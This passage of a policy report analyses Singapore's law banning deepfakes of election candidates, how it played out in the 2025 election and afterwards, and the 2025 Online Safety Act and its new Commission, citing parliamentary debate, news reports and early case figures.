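
Other academics, including Soon, were more favourable. She called the bill "surgical", but in the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Go beyond laws to keep AI from tainting elections* (2024), she and Samantha Quek wanted the bill to do more to show where content comes from, for example through labels.

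International rights groups have said little about ELIONA. CIVICUS Monitor criticised POFMA and the blocking of foreigners' posts in its August 2025 update on Singapore, but did not mention the deepfake ban. The US-based group Freedom House also did not mention the ban in its 2025 report on internet freedom, which it had shortened because of budget constraints.

### The May 2025 election

The ban first applied when the writ was issued on 15 April 2025, ahead of the vote on 3 May. That day, former president Halimah Yacob said she would go to the police over a deepfake in which she appeared to criticise the government (Marketing-Interactive, *Halimah Yacob files police report over deepfake criticising government*, 2025). International IDEA describes the video as a violation of the 2024 rules. But Halimah was not a candidate, so the ban did not cover the video, a gap that Zhulkarnain and Nair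 had asked about.

CNA looked for AI-made videos about the election and found 73 posted between 15 and 19 April, all on TikTok, compared with 64 in the whole month before. The Week's *Surge in AI-generated political videos ahead of Singapore general elections* (2025) reports CNA's finding that 11 of the 73 contained generated or manipulated visuals of prospective candidates and might break the new law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong appeared in seven of the 11. The count rises from 11 to 27 if it includes videos that combined genuine footage of prospective candidates with AI elements such as voice-overs.

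Few of these were obviously illegal. The most widely circulated, with more than 70,000 plays, showed an AI-generated portrait of Wong while a synthetic voice spoke in Thai, under a caption about the dissolution of Parliament. If the voice was only a narrator's, the video did not depict Wong saying anything. Some of the 73 showed politicians in football kit, imperial robes or a Wonder Woman costume, and few viewers would believe these images were real.

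The authorities do not appear to have issued any corrective direction under the deepfake ban. None has been announced, although Teo and her ministry had both said the public would hear about such action. MDDI (2025) later told He that it had made no removal requests over inauthentic accounts during the election, but its answer did not cover whether the Returning Officer had issued any directions.

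The directions the authorities did announce concerned foreigners. On 25 April, MHA (2025) and the Elections Department said IMDA had told Meta to block Facebook posts by two Malaysian politicians and a former Singaporean who is now an Australian citizen. One of the Malaysians had expressed support for a candidate. The Australian had accused Malay-Muslim MPs of failing their community, and the other Malaysian had reposted this. None of the posts was a deepfake. According to The Star's *Foreign posts fan election tensions* (2025), the rules against such foreign posts date from 2023. CIVICUS Monitor said the rules undermine the critical discourse a democracy needs.

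A clause in the ELIONA bill extended corrective directions to the ban on foreigners' election advertising. So the first prominent use of Teo's law seems to have been against genuine posts by real people rather than deepfakes.

In July 2025 Teo said Singapore had not seen "a surge in egregious misinformation or malicious synthetic content" during the election, and that people had mostly used AI for memes, parodies and light-hearted voice-overs. CNA's early count is consistent with this, though it covers only five days. It is unclear how much the ban helped, because it may have deterred some people, or few may have wanted to make malicious fakes in an election that the PAP was almost certain to win.

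Fake accounts seem to have been the larger problem. According to International IDEA, more than 900 of them had posted over 5,000 coordinated comments on Facebook by 29 April. ELIONA does not cover written comments from fake accounts unless the comments include a deepfake of a candidate.

### Deepfakes between elections

He and Yip had both wanted the ban to last longer than the election period, and events in early 2026 supported their concern. CNA analysed nearly 300 Chinese-language AI videos on YouTube over three weeks and found that seven in ten attacked Wong, often with invented stories of infighting. Malay Mail (2026) reported that the videos came from more than 30 channels and had drawn millions of views since late 2025. A 20-minute video of this kind cost as little as US$1 to US$2 to make, according to a March commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies.

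YouTube terminated the channels that CNA had flagged, but others appeared. Fadli Fawzi asked why no minister had issued a POFMA correction over a video that called Wong's resignation a foregone conclusion. MDDI (2026) replied that Singaporeans would know the storylines were "entirely made-up", and that YouTube had already removed most of the videos.

The news site The Online Citizen, which has often received POFMA orders, contrasted this with the government's original case for the law in *Govt declines to issue POFMA directions over AI-generated videos targeting PM Wong* (2026). It recalled that ministers had told Parliament in 2019 that the main threats were bots, fake accounts and foreign operations. A correction notice on a deleted video reaches nobody, which gave the government a practical reason to hold back, but a minister could have ordered YouTube to notify people who had already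 watched the videos.

The ministry's reasoning also fits poorly with Teo's argument in 2024, when she told MPs that a fake deserved a ban if even some people would reasonably believe it. Now the test seemed to be what Singaporeans in general would believe. Sylvia Lim of the Workers' Party raised this issue in May 2026, when she asked whether the government tests deepfakes of political office-holders on vulnerable groups before deciding that they are obviously fabricated. MDDI (2026) replied that it weighs a range of factors in each case and acknowledged that some people are less confident about telling fact from falsehood online, but it did not say whether it runs such tests.

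Teo herself had cited a Cyber Security Agency survey in which only one in four people could tell deepfakes from genuine videos. The survey makes Lim's question reasonable, though it doesn't prove the ministry wrong, because people who miss the signs of AI may still recognise an absurd story.

A longer ban would not necessarily have covered these videos. ELIONA applies to a video only if it shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do, and many of these videos instead made false claims about Wong. A video in which a synthetic presenter announces that Wong is about to resign is closer to Teo's AI podcast.

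Teo had told He and Yip that she aimed to introduce a code of practice under POFMA in 2025. It would require large platforms to deal with manipulated content at all times, including between elections, with measures such as labelling. She said the companies had been receptive.

The code does not seem to have appeared by August 2026, when the MP Alex Yeo asked about mandatory labels for AI-generated content. MDDI (2026) cited the two Codes of Practice for Online Safety and voluntary guidelines for chatbots, but did not mention a code on manipulated content. It said it would follow developments abroad and how techniques such as watermarking matured, and assess whether to make them mandatory.

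## The 2025 Act and the Online Safety Commission

The Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act (OSRAA) applies all year and to far more people than the deepfake ban, which protects election candidates for a few weeks at a time. It gives victims of online abuse an agency that can order the removal of content, a way to find out who posted it, and new grounds for suing. Parliament passed it on 5 November 2025 after more than eight hours of debate, according to Asia News Network's *Singapore Parliament passes online harms Bill* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* dates the President's assent to 25 November.

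### Teo's case for a new agency

In 2022 Teo told MPs who wanted a separate online safety commissioner that IMDA had the experience to do the job. In 2025 she asked Parliament to create one. She explained why victims needed more help, Minister of State Rahayu Mahzam explained the Commission's powers, and Law Minister Edwin Tong covered lawsuits and the identification of perpetrators.

"In too many cases, we actually know the victims," Teo told MPs, but her opening speech in November relied on surveys and did not describe any of them. Singapore Law Watch's *New online harms support centre to operate from 2026* reported that in that year's budget debate she had cited an 18-year-old whose face someone had put on another person's nude body in a video.

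The most relevant figures came from SG Her Empowerment (SHE), a group that grew out of an alliance Teo's ministry had set up. In its 2023 study, two in five survivors of online harms reported at least one severe effect, such as depression or self-harm. Three in four victims chose not to voice opinions online for fear of becoming a target. The second figure gave Teo an argument about free speech as well as safety, because harassment can silence people. Her ministry's finding that more than four in five people had encountered harmful content in the past year is weaker support, because it includes violent and sexual content in general, which often has no victim who could file a report.

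Teo also cited IMDA's finding that platforms were slow to act on valid reports and ignored many of them. She added that victims found the courts complex and expensive, and often could not confirm who had harmed them.

Teo took Australia's eSafety Commissioner as her model. That office began by dealing with child abuse images and the cyberbullying of children, and Singapore's Commission is also starting with only some of the harms covered by its law.

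### The 13 harms

The Government Gazette's *Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Bill* (2025) defines 13 harms. The Commission has handled the first five in this table since 29 June 2026.

| Harm | What it covers | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Online harassment | Threatening, abusive, insulting, sexual or indecent material likely to cause distress | Yes |
| Doxxing | Publishing a person's identifying details, apparently to cause distress | Yes |
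| Online stalking | Persistent unwanted contact or attention | Yes |
| Intimate image abuse | Sharing, selling or advertising intimate images without consent | Yes |
| Image-based child abuse | Images of the sexual or physical abuse of children under 16 | Yes |
| Non-consensual disclosure of private information | Publishing facts that were not widely known, such as an illness | Not yet |
| Online impersonation | Convincingly pretending to be someone else | Not yet |
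| Inauthentic material abuse | Realistic digital fakes of someone's words or actions | Not yet |
| Publication of false material | Harmful false statements of fact about a person | Not yet |
| Publication of a statement harmful to reputation | Statements that damage a person's reputation and cause some further harm | Not yet |
| Online instigation of disproportionate harm | Stirring up the public against someone out of proportion to what they did | Not yet |
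| Incitement of enmity | Stirring up hatred or hostility against a group | Not yet |
| Incitement of violence | Stirring up unlawful violence against a group | Not yet |

The minister for digital development can add further harms by regulation. Rahayu Mahzam promised to use this power "judiciously" (*Second Reading Opening Speech By MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, 2025).

### Where deepfakes fall

The Commission can already act on sexual deepfakes. The bill defines an intimate image to include one "altered or generated by any means", such as a realistic AI-made video of someone in a sexual act. The definition excludes images that no reasonable person would believe, such as a real face pasted on a cartoon body, but these may still count as harassment. Rahayu said the law would have helped students at the Singapore Sports School, where student-athletes made and circulated deepfake nudes of schoolmates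 in 2024.

Other deepfakes fall under inauthentic material abuse, a broad category that is not yet in force. It would cover a photo of a car hitting a pedestrian if someone had edited in your number plate, even if you do not appear in the photo. Until the category takes effect, a victim can report such a fake only if it also meets the definition of another harm, such as harassment.

A video with a prominent "AI-generated" label falls outside this category, because a reasonable person would no longer believe it. The candidate deepfake ban has no such exception, and Teo's reasons for that apply just as well to a fake of a private citizen. Someone who reposted the video without its label could still be liable, but the person who made it might not be.

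### Two reports, step by step

The doxxing victims in the Commission's first month included two children whose phone numbers and photos someone had posted online, according to Koh (2026), in *Young victims of doxxing among 200 cases*. A parent in that position can report directly to the Commission through its website for free, describing what happened and attaching links or screenshots. An officer then considers whether a reasonable person would conclude that the poster probably meant to cause harassment, alarm, distress or humiliation.

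The Commissioner needs only "reason to suspect" a harm to order the poster, the group's administrator or the platform to act by a set time. The Commissioner can decide on the report alone, without hearing from the poster.

An adult who receives abusive comments must first report them to the platform. If the platform does not respond adequately within 24 hours, the victim can report to the Commission, according to the Ministry of Law's *The Online Safety Commission Begins Operations on 29 June 2026* (2026). The same rule applies to stalking. Officers have more to judge in these cases than in most cases involving intimate images, because messages that are mild individually can amount to harassment together, and the Commissioner may also consider whether the sender behaved reasonably.

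The directions available depend on who receives them:

- **The poster** may have to remove the material, stop posting anything similar or, for some harms, publish the victim's reply.
- **A group's administrator** may also have to close the group, ban a member or display a warning label for up to 18 months.
- **A platform** may have to block the material in Singapore, restrict an account or show users the victim's reply.
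- **Six large platforms with extra duties** may also have to block identical copies, stop a banned user from returning with a new account, or make certain posts less prominent for up to three months.

Some directions use a username or keyword to cover a class of posts, including future ones. Under the bill, such a direction remains valid even if it also covers harmless posts.

An individual who ignores a direction faces a fine of up to S$20,000, 12 months in prison, or both. The maximum fine for a company is S$500,000, half the maximum under the 2022 Act. Daily fines can follow a conviction. The Commissioner can also order internet providers to block the site or group, or app stores to stop offering the platform's app. Rahayu said the Commission would use these orders only after careful consideration, because they affect every user in Singapore.

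### Identifying the perpetrator

Victims who do not know who harmed them can ask the Commission for the person's identity if they are considering or planning a lawsuit. They normally have 12 months to apply. If the Commissioner reasonably suspects that a user committed one of the harms, the Commissioner can order the six large platforms to take reasonable steps to identify that user. A platform might, for example, withhold some functions until the user provides identifying details.

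The Commissioner can forbid the victim from publishing the name or using it for anything else, and a breach carries up to 12 months in prison. But the bill does not require the Commissioner to tell users before revealing who they are. The Act's review process covers directions and blocking orders but not identity disclosures. A user who objects would presumably have to seek judicial review, perhaps after the victim already has the name.

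### Two stages of review

Someone who disagrees with a direction, or with a refusal to give one, can ask the Commissioner to reconsider within 14 days, free of charge. They can then appeal to the Online Safety Appeal Panel within 14 days, for S$200. The panel's six members include specialists in law and clinical psychology, and its chair is the law professor Leslie Chew. A committee of at least three members hears each appeal and can overturn the Commissioner's decision. The direction stays in force during reconsideration and appeal unless the Commissioner or the panel's chair decides otherwise.

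This gives recipients more recourse than the 2022 Act, under which appeals go to the minister, but the minister for digital development appoints the panel. If a direction went only to a platform, the person who wrote the post can use the process only if regulations extend it to such people.

### The new lawsuits

The statutory torts let victims sue three kinds of defendant, including people who shared intimate or child abuse images. If a claim over such images succeeds against the person who shared them, the court must award at least S$5,000 per image. Victims of harassment, doxxing and stalking can still sue the perpetrator under the 2014 harassment law.

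Victims can also sue administrators and platforms over any of the five harms now in force. The victim first sends an Online Harm Notice, and the recipient must then take reasonable steps within a reasonable time. If the harmful material is still up after that, the court presumes the recipient failed in this duty unless the recipient proves otherwise. An administrator who knowingly runs a group where members share such material can be liable without notice.

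The presumption helps victims, who cannot see how a platform handled their complaint. It also gives platforms a reason to remove borderline posts, because leaving one up could make them liable for damages. The bill reduces this risk slightly in two ways. The Commission can issue a direction over a series of messages that are each mild, but the definition of harassment for lawsuits against platforms and administrators does not include that cumulative test. Platforms and administrators can also sue anyone who sends them a frivolous or knowingly false notice.

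### The Workers' Party's amendments

The Workers' Party supported the bill, but He Ting Ru proposed amendments, including a "fair comment" exception to harassment and "public interest" exceptions to two other harms, disclosing private information and instigating disproportionate harm. Rahayu Mahzam (2025), in *Second reading Closing Speech by MOS Rahayu Mahzam*, replied that the Commissioner could already weigh these factors, and that an exception would automatically stop the Commission from acting. Teo (2025), in *Second reading Closing Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, said bad actors could use an overriding public interest exemption as a shield.

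Teo's concern is reasonable, since people who publish a stranger's medical history may well claim to serve the public. But the Commissioner "may" consider whether a post was reasonable and does not have to. People sued over intimate images are better protected, because reasonable conduct is a defence in court.

The party also wanted final appeals to go to the courts. In her opening speech, Teo had stressed the need to avoid drawn-out investigations and appeals, which could make victims relive the abuse. But a further appeal would not necessarily have delayed removals, because directions normally stay in force during a challenge.

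In response to the proposal for annual reports to Parliament, Rahayu said that the Commission would consider publishing regular reports on its website and that MPs could ask for figures. He had also suggested adding sexual grooming and the promotion of suicide or self-harm to the list of harms. Rahayu said that other laws covered both, and that grooming often happens over many messages that may each be harmless.

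Teo said the government did not disagree with the intent behind the amendments and asked the party to withdraw them. Parliament voted them down, according to Viet Nam News' *Singapore Parliament passes online harms bill*.

### Overreach and privacy

MPs also debated whether the Commissioner should need "reasonable grounds to believe" that harm had occurred, a higher threshold than "reason to suspect". Rahayu said the lower threshold already applied under the Online Criminal Harms Act and would let the Commission act in time.

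Pritam Singh, the Leader of the Opposition, asked about the minister's power to give the Commissioner directions. Teo said there was no intention to interfere in specific cases, and that the power could properly be used, for example, to set priorities for resources. Rahayu said the Commissioner would make the final decision in every case. But the bill allows the minister to give "general or special" directions on the use of the Commissioner's powers, and the Commissioner must follow them. An express ban on directions about individual cases would have put Teo's assurance into law.

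Tin Pei Ling and Yeo Wan Ling, both PAP MPs, worried that people would misuse reports to attack others. Rahayu replied that giving false information was an offence and that the Commission could refuse further reports from people who persistently abused the system. The bill also bars government agencies from reporting harm done to them. A minister could still file a report as an individual, though Teo said the threshold would be the same "no matter who that someone is".

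On privacy, Rahayu told Singh that the Commissioner could not seize devices. But the bill lets the Commissioner order people to hand over passwords if an investigation needs information on a computer. It also covers more private conversations than Teo's two earlier laws, because harassment and intimate image abuse can happen in a message to one person. The main protection is that the Commission does not monitor conversations and acts only on reports.

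CIVICUS and Human Rights Watch do not appear to have published a detailed critique of this Act. The criticisms above came from MPs, though CIVICUS's objections to vague terms in POFMA might also apply to parts of the Act.

### Which categories could reach political speech

Most of the categories closest to political speech are not yet in force. The incitement of enmity category protects groups "of any description", so it could cover supporters of a party as well as a religious community. Under the bill, causing offence is not enough, and the Commissioner must consider how intense the feelings are and whether the post dehumanises people. This test is stricter than the one for the 2022 Act's racial and religious category, which covers ridicule, but the incitement category protects many more kinds of groups.

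The category on harm to reputation goes beyond POFMA by covering opinions and true statements as well as false ones. A politician could therefore report an accurate article if it damaged their reputation and caused some further harm. The Commissioner could require the publisher or platform to carry a reply, but could not remove the article. Rahayu presented the reply as a quick alternative or addition to a defamation suit. Refusing to carry it would be a crime, but the Commissioner could not block the site for refusing.

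The same limit applies to false material, except for false claims that a person endorses or is linked to a business, investment or fundraising site. The Commissioner can order the removal of such claims. This exception makes sense because so many scams use the faces of well-known people.

The category on disproportionate harm, which the government aims at "cancel campaigns", gives political campaigning the strongest protection of any category. It exempts calls to vote for a candidate, join a political activity or remove an office-holder, but has no specific exemption for consumer boycotts or for campaigns to get a private employee sacked. Rahayu said people could still call out bad behaviour.

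The harassment provision needs more attention for now because it is already in force. A harsh post about an MP could be insulting and likely to humiliate, and the definition has no exception for political criticism. Much would depend on what the Commissioner considers reasonable. Teo and Rahayu promised guidelines on this.

### The record so far

The Commissioner, Francis Ng, told Lee and Koh (2026), in *New Online Safety Commission opens its doors to help victims*, that he wanted a body "worthy of public confidence". AsiaOne's *Singapore's new Online Safety Commission has seen around 200 cases* (2026) reported Tong's announcement on 24 July that the Commission had received around 200 cases. The total passed 500 within two months. Both figures average about eight reports a day, so demand seems to have been fairly steady.

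Doxxing and harassment were the most common complaints. Ng discussed a sextortion case involving AI on *500+ reports in 2 months*, a podcast presented by Zachariah (2026). Ng also discussed a dispute over the phrase "eat slipper rice", which the programme listed as a case where context matters.

More than 90% of the reports referred to platforms had been resolved by late September, according to *Online Safety Commission received over 500 reports in first two months* (Sardar, 2026). This looks much better than most of the results in IMDA's tests, in which platforms did not know a regulator was behind the complaints, and it supports Teo's view that victims need an agency's backing. But the percentage does not show how many reports the Commission referred, how quickly the platforms acted, or whether "resolved" always meant removing the content.

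There seem to be no public figures for directions, compliance or appeals, and no removal dispute appears to have become public. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the Commission mostly persuades platforms or orders them to act, or how often it turns victims away.
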